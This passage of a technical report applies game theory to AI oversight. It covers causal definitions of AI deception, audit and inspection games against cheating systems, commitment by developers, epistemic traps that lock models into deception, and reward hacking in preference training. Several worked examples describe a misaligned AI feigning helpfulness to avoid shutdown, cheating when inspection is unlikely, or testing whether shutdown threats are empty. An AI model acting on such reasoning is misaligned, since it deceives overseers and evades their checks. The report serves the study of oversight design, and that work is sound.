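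If the attacker didn't know about the AI, it would still choose R and the defender would get 4. The advice is worth 1 to the defender when the attacker doesn't anticipate it and −1 when the attacker does. The AI can't avoid this loss by deciding to stay silent. Once it knows the state, revealing it always helps the defender, so the attacker would not expect silence.

This result assumes that the players trust the AI. If its messages are cheap talk that the defender can ignore, the game also has a babbling equilibrium. In that equilibrium, the defender declines to guess, the attacker chooses R and the defender gets 3. The AI then lowers the defender's payoff in only one of the two equilibria. If the AI can prove what it reports, the babbling equilibrium disappears, because the AI would do better by revealing the state.

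Mattsson and colleagues show that public advice can do much more damage. In their example, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the AI knows which. The AI can publicly prove the defender's type. The attacker then chooses a major attack, a minor attack or no attack. The defender gets 3 if there is no attack and 2 after a minor one. A major attack gives a strong defender 0 and a weak one −10. Against a strong defender, the attacker gets −2 from a major attack, 1 from a minor attack and 2 from not attacking. Against a weak defender, the corresponding payoffs are 3, 2 and 0.

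Without the AI, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor attack and 1 from no attack, so it chooses a minor attack and the defender gets 2. With the AI, a strong defender benefits from disclosure, because the attacker doesn't attack a defender it knows is strong. The AI therefore reveals strength whenever it can. The attacker then infers weakness from silence and responds with a major attack. The defender gets 3 when strong and −10 when weak, for an average of −3.5. A binding promise of silence would restore the payoff of 2, but without one the AI would disclose whenever the defender was strong.

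Selective silence can also help the defender. In another example, four states are equally likely. Only the defender's choice affects who wins in two of them, and only the attacker's choice does in the other two. The player whose choice matters can always win if they know the state. Without advice, each player wins half the time, and the same is true if the AI always announces the state. If it announces only the states in which the defender's choice matters, the defender wins in all of those and in half of the others, or 3/4 of the time. The AI has no reason to announce the other states, because doing so would help only the attacker.

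The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that in strategic situations, information can leave the person who has it worse off. An accurate and well-intentioned AI adviser can therefore harm its user if others know about it. A test that compares a defender's choices with and without the AI would miss this harm if the attacker's behavior stayed the same during the test.

### Deception as a causal effect

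An exaggerated report, like those in the cheap-talk experiments, deceives only a user who doesn't correct for the exaggeration. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) therefore defines deception by its effect on behavior, without referring to beliefs or intentions. The definition applies at a given Nash equilibrium and has three parts.

An agent has an incentive to *influence* a variable if some worse strategy would have changed the variable, however the other players best responded. It has an incentive to *signal* a fact to another player if it has an incentive to influence that player's decision, but would have no such incentive in any equilibrium if that player could see the fact directly. It has an incentive to *deceive* the player about the fact if, in addition, the player's decisions in the equilibrium differ from the best responses the player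 would make after seeing the fact.

For example, suppose an AI system is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and only the system knows which. The system chooses whether to help humans, and a human sees this choice and decides whether to shut the system down. The human gets 1 for shutting down a misaligned system or leaving an aligned one running, and −1 otherwise. An aligned system gets 1 for helping and −1 for not helping, and a misaligned one gets the reverse. Both types also get 10 if they stay running and −10 if the human shuts them down.

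In one equilibrium, both types help and the human shuts down only systems that don't help. A misaligned system gets −1 + 10 = 9 by helping, instead of 1 − 10 = −9 by refusing. If only the aligned type helped, the human would shut down every misaligned system, so by the definition the AI has an incentive to influence the human's decision. It would not have this incentive if the human could see its type, because the human would then shut down misaligned systems whatever they did. The AI's incentive is therefore to signal its type. The AI also has an incentive to deceive, because the human never shuts it down in this equilibrium but would do so half the time if the human knew its type.

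Ward and colleagues study two-player games in which an agent has an incentive to signal a fact. They prove that the agent has an incentive to deceive if and only if its strategy is not *truthful*. A strategy is truthful if, under every best response to it, the other player acts as if they had seen the fact. By this standard, an exaggerated report is truthful if the other player always corrects for the exaggeration.

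An agent's incentives can differ between equilibria of the same game, so a claim such as "workers in the hiring game have an incentive to deceive the firm" is incomplete unless it specifies the equilibrium. In the version of the game where university costs a lazy worker 6 and a hard-working worker 1, there is an equilibrium in which no worker attends university and the firm hires everyone. If the firm could see temperament, it would reject lazy workers, so the worker has an incentive to deceive the firm. In the separating equilibrium, only hard-working workers attend and the firm hires only graduates. The worker has an incentive to signal but none to deceive, because the firm already makes the decisions it would make if it could see temperament.

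The definition also covers cases that many people wouldn't call deception. When nobody goes to university, a lazy worker makes no false statement and only avoids a degree that would leave them worse off even if it got them a job. Ward and colleagues intend the definition to be broad. It includes omissions, and even denying someone access to information that the AI itself doesn't have. They argue that a high standard of truthfulness may be desirable in safety-critical applications. But an incentive to deceive in this sense is not evidence that a system intends to mislead anyone.

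### Extensions since 2023

An influence diagram with several agents is a *causal game* if its arrows represent causal effects. Mishra and colleagues allow interventions that only some agents see, and show that every intervention in a causal game combines four basic operations: fixing a variable, fixing a mechanism, adding a variable and removing one. They apply this to taxes and rewards, and to agents that commit to a strategy before the game begins. *Attaining Human's Desirable Outcomes in Human-AI Interaction via Structural Causal Games* (2024) uses anticipated interventions to steer people and AI systems toward outcomes that the people prefer.

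*Causality and Strategic Reasoning* (Fox, 2024) covers forgetful agents, whose games may have no Nash equilibrium in behavioral strategies. It addresses this with mixed strategies and two forms of correlated equilibrium, in which players can coordinate their random choices. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) starts from a causal model and builds a game in which each move is an intervention on the variables an agent controls. One can then ask what an agent's strategic decision caused.

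Maiti and Bareinboim (2026), in *Sequential Causal Games*, add agents' natural inclinations to games with several steps. An inclination can contain information about circumstances that the agent cannot observe directly. In their version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two environments look identical to players who choose their actions without regard to their inclinations. But if both players follow their inclinations, each gets an average payoff of 0 in one environment and about −2.4 in the other, because the inclinations fit the hidden circumstances only in the first. An agent can sometimes do better by using its inclination as evidence before acting.

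In a *Causal Nash equilibrium*, each player first chooses a kind of policy, such as following instinct, choosing actions deliberately or using instinct as evidence. The players then reach a Nash equilibrium within those limits. A player may do better by ruling out a more flexible kind of policy, for much the same reason that information can have negative value.

The word "sequential" in Maiti and Bareinboim's title refers to games with several steps. They do not define sequential equilibrium, which requires beliefs as well as strategies. Hammond and colleagues left that definition to future work, and later extensions do not appear to have supplied one for causal games. An analyst can instead convert a causal game into a tree and find its sequential equilibria there. The analyst can also use trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, which Hammond and colleagues have defined for diagrams and which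 gives the same outcomes as sequential equilibrium for almost all payoffs.

### Reporting a range

An incentive claim about several agents needs more than a payoff table, because the incentives can depend on which equilibrium the agents play. The analyst should name the solution concept, find all the equilibria that satisfy it, calculate the quantity of interest in each one and report the range. The claim should also specify who knows about any intervention.

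For example, consider the claim that a lazy worker in the hiring game has an incentive to go to university. In the version about AI testing, this corresponds to a misaligned system having an incentive to behave well in a test. If the firm hires graduates with probability a and non-graduates with probability b, going to university instead of staying away changes a lazy worker's payoff by 5(a − b) − 2. With the original cost of 2, this gives the following ranges:

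| Lazy worker's gain from university | Nobody goes | Hard-working go half the time | Everyone goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sequential equilibrium** | −7 to −2 | −1 | 0 to 3 |
| **Sequential equilibrium with D1** | −7 to −2 | −1 | 3 |

Under sequential equilibrium alone, the gain can be anywhere from −7 to 3, so the claim is true in some equilibria and false in others. D1 makes the incentive definite when everyone goes, but it doesn't rule out the equilibria in which the incentive is absent. Asserting the claim without qualification requires a reason to expect the equilibrium in which everyone goes. Assigning probabilities to the equilibria would give a single number, but those probabilities would need justification too.

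Whether an intervention benefits agents can depend on which equilibrium they were in before it, so claims about its effect require a comparison with each possible one. The announced lottery always gives workers 4.25 on average, which is 0.75 less than they get when nobody goes to university, 0.25 more than when hard-working workers go half the time, and 0.75 more than when everyone goes.

Some incentive claims hold in every equilibrium, so they can be stated without specifying the other agents' strategies. For example, a hard-working worker always gains 1 more from university than a lazy one, because the firm treats their degrees identically and university costs the hard-working worker 1 less.

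## Rationalizability and the assumptions behind equilibrium

The ranges reported for the hiring game cover all of its equilibria, but they hold only if the players are in one of them. An equilibrium strategy is a best response to what the other players do, but players usually have to choose before they can see what the others do. Game theorists have tried to justify equilibrium either from what players know about each other before they start or from what they learn by playing.

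### Common knowledge and rationalizability

A fact is *mutual knowledge* if every player knows it. It is *common knowledge* if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Aumann's theorem on backward induction uses common knowledge. Suppose a developer emails its inspection rate separately to two AI agents. The rate is then mutual knowledge between the agents, but neither knows that the other received the email. A single message addressed to both comes much closer to common knowledge. If K(E) is the event that everyone knows E, E is common knowledge when E, K(E), K(K(E)) and all further repetitions are true. "Knowing" something here usually means only assigning it probability 1.

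In 1984 the economists Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently asked what follows if only the game and the players' rationality are common knowledge. Their answer was that players will choose *rationalizable* strategies. A rationalizable strategy is a best response to some belief about what the others will do, and that belief gives positive probability only to strategies that are themselves best responses to beliefs of the same kind. To find these strategies, an analyst removes every strategy that is never a best response, then repeats this in the smaller game until no more can be removed. In two-player games, this is the same as repeatedly removing strictly dominated strategies.

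Suppose a system can comply, cheat a little or cheat a lot, while an auditor can do nothing, make a spot check or inspect fully. The system never benefits from cheating a lot, because users soon notice. A full inspection would also remove the benefit of cheating a little, but it is worthwhile for the auditor only if the system cheats a lot.

| | Nothing | Spot check | Full inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
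| **Comply** | 0, 0 | 0, −1 | 0, −3 |
| **Small cheat** | 2, −4 | 1, −2 | −4, −3 |
| **Large cheat** | −1, −20 | −1, −10 | −4, −3 |

Four rounds of elimination leave a single answer:

1. Complying always gives the system more than a large cheat, so the large cheat goes.
2. Against the two options that remain, a spot check always gives the auditor more than a full inspection, so the full inspection goes.
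3. Without full inspections, a small cheat always gives the system more than complying, so complying goes.
4. Against a small cheat, a spot check gives the auditor −2 and doing nothing gives −4, so doing nothing goes.

The system cheats a little and the auditor makes a spot check, which is also the game's only Nash equilibrium.

Each round requires more knowledge than the one before. The first requires only that the system be rational, and the second that the auditor know this. In the third, the system must know that the auditor is rational and knows the system is rational. In the fourth, the auditor must know that the system knows all this. If the system doubts the third-round condition and expects a full inspection with probability f and a spot check otherwise, the expected payoff of a small cheat is (1 − f) − 4f = 1 − 5f, so the system complies if f is above 20%. An auditor that appears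 to fear a large cheat can therefore deter small ones, even though a large cheat would be irrational.

### Why rationality alone is not enough

In the original audit game, elimination removes no strategies. For every positive penalty, best responses run in a cycle, so each of the four strategies is a best response to one of the other player's strategies. Any rate of cheating from 0% to 100% is compatible with common knowledge of rationality, whether the penalty is 4 or 9, so we can't use rationalizability to predict whether a larger penalty reduces cheating.

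Rationalizability requires players' beliefs to be justifiable but not correct. Suppose the system cheats because it expects no inspection, and the auditor inspects because it expects cheating. The system can justify its belief by supposing that the auditor expects compliance, because the auditor thinks the system expects an inspection, and so on. Both players are rational, and this can be common knowledge, yet the auditor catches the system, so the system's strategy was not a best response to the auditor's.

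The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) gives the general result that rational players who share a common belief in each other's rationality choose only strategies that survive the repeated removal of strictly dominated ones. Conversely, rational players could choose any combination of surviving strategies under some beliefs of this kind, so a narrower prediction needs a further assumption.

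### What Nash equilibrium requires

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, look for the weakest assumptions that guarantee a Nash equilibrium. They first observe that if each player is rational and knows its own payoffs and the others' strategies, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. No common knowledge is needed, but each player must know the others' strategies, and an auditor who inspects at random is trying to prevent that.

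Their main results therefore concern *conjectures*, which are players' beliefs about what the others will do. In a two-player game, if both players know the payoffs, know that both are rational, and know each other's conjectures, then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

The audit game shows why. Suppose the auditor thinks the system will cheat with probability q, and q is above 1/4. A rational auditor then inspects. The system knows the auditor's conjecture and knows that the auditor is rational, so it is certain of an inspection and complies. The auditor knows what the system expects, so the auditor must be certain of compliance, which contradicts the assumption that q is above 1/4. If q is below 1/4, the same steps make the auditor certain of cheating. So q must be 1/4, and by similar reasoning the system must expect an inspection with probability 1/(1 + P).

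These probabilities describe what the players believe, not what they do. Both players are indifferent between their options, so the theorem doesn't determine whether the system cheats. Raising the penalty from 4 to 9 lowers the system's estimate of the chance of an inspection from 20% to 10% and leaves the auditor's estimate of cheating at 25%. To conclude that systems will cheat on 25% of jobs, an analyst must also assume that the auditor's estimate is accurate.

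A player can sometimes realistically know another player's conjecture. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows the customer statistics the salesman relies on. Similarly, an AI system could know an auditor's estimate of how often such systems cheat if the auditor has published it.

With three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger also assume a common prior and require the conjectures to be common knowledge. One reason is that two players may disagree about a third. But agreement about each player separately isn't enough either. In one of their examples, players 1 and 2 play matching pennies, and everyone thinks each is equally likely to choose heads or tails. Player 3 can take 2 for certain or make a bet that pays 3 if the coins match and 0 if they don't. In the Nash equilibrium the coins are independent, so the bet is worth 1.5 and player 3 takes the 2. But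 if player 3 thinks the coins will match with probability 3/4, the bet is worth 2.25, so player 3 bets. The conjectures and everyone's rationality can be common knowledge here, yet the conjectures are not an equilibrium because the players lack a common prior.

### Correlated equilibrium

A common prior can also replace the assumption that players know each other's conjectures. The result is then a *correlated equilibrium*, a concept that Aumann had introduced in 1974. Suppose a mediator draws a strategy profile from a distribution that everyone knows and privately tells each player its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying when the others obey. If p(s) is the probability of profile s, this means that

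Σ p(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0

for every player i, every instruction sᵢ and every alternative tᵢ, where the sum runs over the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' instructions are independent.

*Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) illustrates the concept with a game of chicken. In this report's version, the players are two delivery robots that meet at a doorway.

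| | Yield | Go |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Go** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the two pure Nash equilibria, one robot goes and the other yields. In the mixed one, each yields with probability 2/3 and gets about 4.67 on average. Suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each robot its move. A robot told to go knows that the other will yield, so it gets 7 by obeying and would get 6 by yielding. A robot told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or go, so it expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from going. Both obey, and each gets 5 on average. No lottery over the Nash equilibria gives both robots this much. The instructions have to be private because a robot told to yield would go if it knew the other had also been told to yield.

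Aumann's derivation of correlated equilibrium replaces the mediator with the players' private information. Each possible state of the world specifies everything that is uncertain, including what each player does. The players share a prior over these states, receive different information, and in every state choose a strategy that maximizes their expected payoff given what they know. So in each state where player i chooses sᵢ, it is at least as good, given i's information, as any alternative tᵢ. It is therefore also at least as good on average across those states, which is the inequality above.

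For the audit game, this is enough to settle the matter. Let a and b be the probabilities that the system complies without and with an inspection, and c and d the probabilities that it cheats without and with one. The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are

a ≤ Pb, b ≤ 3d, Pd ≤ c and 3c ≤ a.

Together they give a ≤ Pb ≤ 3Pd ≤ 3c ≤ a, so all these quantities are equal. Compliance is then three times as likely as cheating, whether or not there is an inspection. The Nash equilibrium is therefore the only correlated equilibrium. Given a common prior and common knowledge of rationality, the overall probability of cheating is 25% for any positive penalty. Tsebelis's conclusion about penalties follows even if neither side knows what the other expects.

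This argument depends heavily on the common prior, an assumption that Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, describes as controversial. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, show that if each player has its own prior, and must choose optimally even in states to which it gave probability zero, the strategies that players can choose are exactly the rationalizable ones. The argument then no longer settles how the audit game will be played. Some disagreements between people and AI systems rule out a common prior, as when a system misunderstands which game it is in.

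### Learning and untested beliefs

Experience could correct players' beliefs about each other, but only about how they act in situations that come up. In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, which Drew Fudenberg and David Levine defined in 1993, each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs, and nothing the player observes contradicts those beliefs. The beliefs can still be wrong about what other players would do in situations that never arise.

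In the shutdown game, for example, suppose the system complies because it believes the developer would carry out its threat to shut the system down for cheating, when the developer actually plans to keep it running. The system never cheats, so it never finds out. This isn't a Nash equilibrium, because the system would gain by cheating against the developer's actual strategy.

A system that expects to play many times may test the threat by cheating once. Suppose it has n jobs left and thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer will shut it down whenever it cheats and a 50% chance that the developer never will. If it isn't shut down, it keeps cheating and gains 1 on every job. If it is, it loses 4 and complies from then on. The test is worth n/2 − 2 on average, so it is better than always complying if n is more than 4. An empty threat is therefore more likely to last against a system that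 has few jobs left or is nearly certain that cheating leads to a shutdown.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that learning can lead to Nash equilibrium in repeated games. Their players use Bayes' rule to learn each other's strategies and always play a best response to their current beliefs. If no player's prior rules out anything that actually happens, the players' forecasts become accurate and play approaches an equilibrium. John Nachbar later found that players generally can't both learn and respond optimally after every possible history. Thomas Norman avoided this problem by requiring players to learn and respond optimally only along the path that play takes.

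Language models don't reliably choose the best response to their beliefs. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) therefore studies agents that draw one hypothesis about the opponent's strategy from their Bayesian posterior and play a best response to it. On a payoff scale from 0 to 1, the expected loss from relying on a single draw is at most the probability that two independent draws would differ. If the agent gives one hypothesis 90% and another 10%, this bound is 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18, and at 99% and 1% it is about 0.02. The loss shrinks toward zero as evidence accumulates. Kang proves that in an infinitely repeated game, such agents eventually play close to some Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game.

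The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Each agent considers a finite list of strategies, and the opponent's true strategy is on it.
- Experience eventually rules out any wrong hypothesis that would affect the agent's decision.
- Every agent sees every action, and carries out the plan it has chosen.
- At least one player could announce a pure action in advance and, after the others responded, get no less than the minimum they could hold it to.

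Kang describes the last condition as excluding games without a pure equilibrium, but the audit game has none and still satisfies it. If the system announced that it would comply, the auditor wouldn't inspect and the system would get 0, which is also the lowest payoff the auditor can hold it to. The game fails only the third assumption, because an auditor sees cheating only when it inspects. The proof would apply if a later check revealed every action.

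Even then, we wouldn't know the effect of a penalty, because a repeated game can have many equilibria, by the folk theorem, and the proof doesn't establish which one the agents approach. The proof also allows agents to keep wrong beliefs about histories that never occur, so empty threats can survive. Kang tested the method with pairs of copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, and gave them the list of possible strategies, so the tests can't show whether a model would think of the right hypothesis against an unfamiliar opponent. Simpler learning rules may reach only a coarse correlated equilibrium, an even weaker concept.

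### Agents whose models exclude the truth

An agent can also keep a wrong belief about something it observes constantly if it cannot represent the truth. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, a concept that the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo developed for such agents. The agent has a limited set of models of its environment and adopts the one that best fits the data its actions produce. An action is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it is optimal under a model that the agent could adopt after taking that action repeatedly.

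For example, suppose users approve of 60% of flattering answers and 80% of honest ones, but the agent assumes the two rates add up to 100%. An agent that always flatters sees 60% approval, infers that honesty would get 40%, and continues to flatter. An agent that is always honest sees 80%, infers that flattery would get 20%, and stays honest. Both behaviors are equilibria, although an agent without this false assumption would learn to be honest. If the true rates were 30% and 40%, each action would make the other look better and the agent would keep switching. Xu and colleagues gave six language models feedback of this kind and found that the models switched most often when both rates were low.

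Their model of deception uses a similar argument. The agent's payoff is 10 for honesty, 100 for successful deception, and −100 for deception that is caught. If the agent thinks the probability of being caught is θ, its expected payoff from deception is 100 − 200θ, which is higher than the payoff from honesty when θ is below 45%. Suppose the true probability is 90%. The agent's long-run behavior then depends on which values of θ it can believe.

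| Values the agent can believe | Belief after repeated deception | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| **0–10%** | 10% | Locked in |
| **10–60%** | 60% | Possible |
| **90–100%** | 90% | Excluded |

In the first case, the agent loses an average of 80 by deceiving, but it never believes the risk is above 10%, so it keeps deceiving. In the second, the agent would learn from deceiving to be honest. Honesty is the only equilibrium, but an honest agent gets no evidence about the risk, so it could come to believe the risk is low and try deception again. In the third, deception is not worthwhile under any belief the agent could hold.

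Xu and colleagues tested this by giving models prompts that described the risk differently. Models given the overconfident prompt deceived nearly every time, even as the true risk approached 100%. Models given the pessimistic prompt almost never did, even when there was no risk. With the middle prompt, deception became less common as the risk rose, but it often persisted when the risk was above 45%. The models followed the beliefs in their prompts despite contrary evidence, but this doesn't show that training gives models such rigid beliefs.

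Xu and colleagues conclude that an agent's possible beliefs, not the size of the penalty, determine whether it deceives. But the 45% threshold depends on the penalty. If the payoff for being caught were −1,000, the threshold would be 90/1,100, or about 8%, and an agent that could believe the risk was 10% would no longer be locked into deceiving. In their model, the true probability of being caught makes no difference as long as it is above the threshold.

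Their model fixes that probability, but an auditor can adapt. Suppose the system in the audit game always expects an inspection rate between 12% and 15%, whatever the auditor does. With a penalty of P = 4, it cheats if it expects a rate below 20%, so it always cheats, even after the auditor responds by inspecting every job. With P = 9, it cheats only if it expects a rate below 10%, so it always complies, even after the auditor stops inspecting. The larger penalty therefore eliminates this system's cheating, contrary to the Nash prediction.

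### When to rely on rationalizability

A conclusion that holds for every rationalizable strategy also holds in every Nash and correlated equilibrium, and so under every refinement. It doesn't require a common prior or a history of play, so it makes sense to run the elimination before looking for equilibria. If elimination settles the question, the analyst should report how many rounds it took, because each round adds an assumption about what players know. The first round depends on one player's rationality. Conclusions that take four rounds are fragile, and level-k models drop the assumption that players reason through every round.

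But an analyst who relies only on such conclusions will often have none to report. Elimination removes nothing in the audit game, the stag hunt or chicken, yet a developer still has to choose a penalty. In those cases it is better to use a stronger concept and state the assumption behind it, such as a common prior, so that others can judge whether it fits the system.

Players can also choose safely without predicting what the other will do. In the audit game, an auditor who inspects every job gets −1 whatever the system does, and a system that always complies gets 0 whatever the auditor does. These are also their payoffs in the Nash equilibrium.

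### Copies of one model

Copies of one AI model seem to satisfy the knowledge conditions unusually well. They have the same weights, so differences between their beliefs come from their prompts and what they have seen since, much as a common prior requires. Each can also predict the other's reasoning by asking what it would conclude in the other's place. But a copy may not know that the other player is a copy or what its prompt contains. The copies can also share a mistake, and then their agreement is no evidence that they are right.

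They may also violate an assumption behind eliminating dominated strategies, that a player doesn't expect the others' choices to depend on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can be rational for a player who expects the other to match whatever it does. In the earlier game about autonomous weapons, suppose each state delegates its decision to a copy of the same model, and each copy thinks the other will match its choice with probability m. The expected payoff is then 2m for limiting and 3(1 − m) + m = 3 − 2m for accelerating, so limiting is better if m is above 3/4.

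People disagree about whether a copy should reason this way. On one view, its choice is evidence of what the other copy will do, so it should take the match into account. On the other, its choice doesn't cause the other copy's choice, so accelerating still gives it 1 more whatever the other does. Correlated equilibrium matches the second view. The players' choices can be correlated, but a deviation is tested with the others' choices held fixed, so both states accelerate in the only correlated equilibrium.

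Correlation between copies also matters to anyone who deals with several of them. Bernheim and Pearce's original definitions of rationalizability require each player to believe that the others choose independently. Brandenburger and Dekel also define a version without this requirement. It can allow more strategies when there are three or more players, and it is the safer choice when some of the players are copies. Suppose a developer has two copies of a model check each piece of work, and each misses 10% of faults. If their errors were independent, only 1% of faults would get past both. If they always make the same errors, 10% get past both, and the second check adds nothing.

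## Stackelberg equilibrium and commitment by developers

In the Nash equilibrium of the audit game, the auditor gets −1, the same as it would get by inspecting every job. It would do better if it could commit to keep inspecting even when the system complies, but in a Nash equilibrium both players are free to change strategy. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player, the *leader*, commits to a strategy, and the other, the *follower*, observes it and plays a best response. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced the idea in 1934.

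The leader's strategy can be mixed, in which case the follower learns the probabilities but not the result of the draw. The follower may have several best responses that give the leader different payoffs, so the definition also needs a rule for ties. Write B(x) for the follower's best responses to the leader's strategy x, and u₁ and u₂ for the payoffs of the leader and the follower. In a *strong* Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, so the leader chooses x to maximize

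max u₁(x, y) over all y in B(x).

In a *weak* Stackelberg equilibrium, ties are broken against the leader, so the leader maximizes its minimum payoff over B(x) instead. *Leadership in Singleton Congestion Games* calls the strong version optimistic and the weak version pessimistic.

### The audit game with commitment

Suppose the auditor announces an inspection rate r and cannot change it later. Cheating is worth 1 − r(1 + P) to the system, so complying is a best response if r is at least 1/(1 + P), which is 1/5 for P = 4. Below that rate the system always cheats, and the auditor gets −4(1 − r) − r = −4 + 3r, which is less than −3.4. At higher rates the system complies and the auditor gets −r. If the system breaks the tie at 1/5 by complying, the auditor's best rate is 1/5.

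| | Nash, P = 4 | Auditor commits, P = 4 | Nash, P = 9 | Auditor commits, P = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Jobs with cheating** | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| **Jobs inspected** | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **System's expected payoff** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Auditor's expected payoff** | −1 | −0.2 | −1 | −0.1 |

The auditor inspects no more often than in the Nash equilibrium, yet cheating stops. A larger penalty now helps too, because the auditor can deter all cheating with half as many inspections. Tsebelis's conclusion that penalties have no effect on crime depended on the auditor being free to reduce inspections until cheating became worthwhile again.

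At an inspection rate of 20%, the system loses nothing by cheating, and if it did cheat, the auditor would get −3.4. A weak Stackelberg equilibrium doesn't exist because 20% doesn't reliably deter cheating, and for any rate above 20%, a slightly lower one would still deter it and give the auditor a higher payoff. An auditor can avoid the problem by inspecting 21% of jobs. Cheating is then worth −0.05 to the system, and the auditor gets −0.21.

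Misestimating the penalty is a bigger danger. If the penalty P for being caught is 3 instead of 4, the threshold is 25%, so an auditor who inspects 21% of jobs deters nothing and gets a payoff of −3.37. An auditor who thinks P could be anywhere from 3 to 5 should inspect 26% of jobs.

If the auditor could also set an arbitrarily large penalty, it could deter cheating with ever fewer inspections, so there would be no best commitment. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) finds a similar problem in contracts that pay for AI work. A principal who commits to random inspections can always save money by inspecting less and raising the payment for inspected work in proportion, so the model has no Stackelberg equilibrium. Very rare inspections also deter only a system that already knows about the penalty. At an inspection rate of 0.1%, a system that learned only from its own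 experience would cheat about 1,000 times before its first punishment.

### Why commitment cannot hurt the leader

A leader who can commit to any mixed strategy does at least as well in a strong Stackelberg equilibrium as in any Nash equilibrium of the original game. To prove this, take a Nash equilibrium in which the leader plays x and the follower plays y, and suppose the leader commits to x. Since y is a best response to x and the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, the follower will choose a response at least as good for the leader as y. Committing to x therefore gives the leader at least its Nash payoff, and another commitment may give it more. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves a more general result that also covers correlated equilibrium and takes account of ties.

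The argument requires mixed strategies. An auditor that could commit only to inspecting every job or none would get −1 or −4, so it would gain nothing over the Nash equilibrium. The follower must also not see the result of the random draw, so an auditor should announce its inspection rate but keep the schedule secret.

Commitment can also mean giving up an option, as with the AI adviser that would do better to bind itself to silence.

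### Finding the best commitment

In 2006 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed how to compute a strong Stackelberg equilibrium of a two-player game with linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a weighted sum under constraints that are also weighted sums. For each pure strategy t of the follower, the analyst finds the best commitment to which t is a best response. If the leader plays s with probability p(s), the problem is to maximize

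Σ p(s) u₁(s, t)

subject to

Σ p(s) u₂(s, t) ≥ Σ p(s) u₂(s, t′) for every t′,

where the sums run over the leader's pure strategies and the probabilities are nonnegative and add up to 1. The leader then compares the solutions and uses the best one. Some strategies, such as strictly dominated ones, have no solution because no commitment makes them a best response.

The audit game requires two such linear programs. To induce compliance, the auditor maximizes −r subject to 0 ≥ 1 − 5r, which gives r = 1/5 and a payoff of −0.2. To induce cheating, it maximizes −4 + 3r subject to 1 − 5r ≥ 0, which gives the same r but a payoff of −3.4. The auditor therefore induces compliance. A game in which the follower has n strategies requires n linear programs, each of which a computer can solve quickly, whereas no known algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium quickly in every large two-player game. All strong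 Stackelberg equilibria also give the leader the same payoff, so an analyst can predict that payoff without selecting an equilibrium.

The problem becomes much harder if the leader doesn't know the follower's type, because each type has its own best response. With n strategies and k types, there are nᵏ combinations of responses to check, each with its own linear program. Three strategies and ten types give 59,049 linear programs. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the general problem is NP-hard. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) notes that finding the best commitment is also hard when there are two followers. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) lets the leader also promise payments that depend on the outcome, and finds that some versions of the problem are easy to solve and others are NP-hard.

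Hidden types cause less trouble in the audit game, where the auditor chooses only the inspection rate. In the earlier version with 10% of systems misaligned, the auditor never inspected and got −0.4. By committing to inspect 20% of jobs, it deters all cheating and gets −0.2. Never inspecting is better for the auditor only if fewer than 5% of systems are misaligned.

### Preference training as a leader-follower game

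In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, the developer fits a reward model that predicts their choices, and a training algorithm adjusts a language model to score well on it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats the developer as the leader and the training algorithm as the follower. If π is the trained model's distribution over responses, π₀ is that of a reference model and r is the reward model's score, the follower maximizes

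E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E[r] is the expected score, KL is a measure of how far π has moved from π₀, and β is the weight that the developer puts on staying close. The best response multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the reference model gives an honest answer 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time, and the reward model mistakenly scores the flattering answer 1 point higher. With β = 1, the trained model flatters 23% of the time, and with β = 0.25 it does so 86% of the time. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns high scores in ways the developer didn't want, and here it is a best response to a badly chosen commitment. The reward model overrates 10% of the reference model's answers but up to 86% of the trained model's, so the developer has to judge a reward model by how accurately it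 scores the trained model's answers.

A second Stackelberg game can help find such errors in advance. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026), one language model, the leader, responds to a prompt, and another, the follower, sees that response and writes an alternative. The follower tries to make several preference models disagree about which response is better, while the leader tries to write responses on which they will agree. People can then label the comparisons that cause the most disagreement. In tests with a synthetic substitute for human judgment, the trained pair found more comparisons in which the preference models, on average, preferred the worse response. But the method would miss errors on which the preference models agree.

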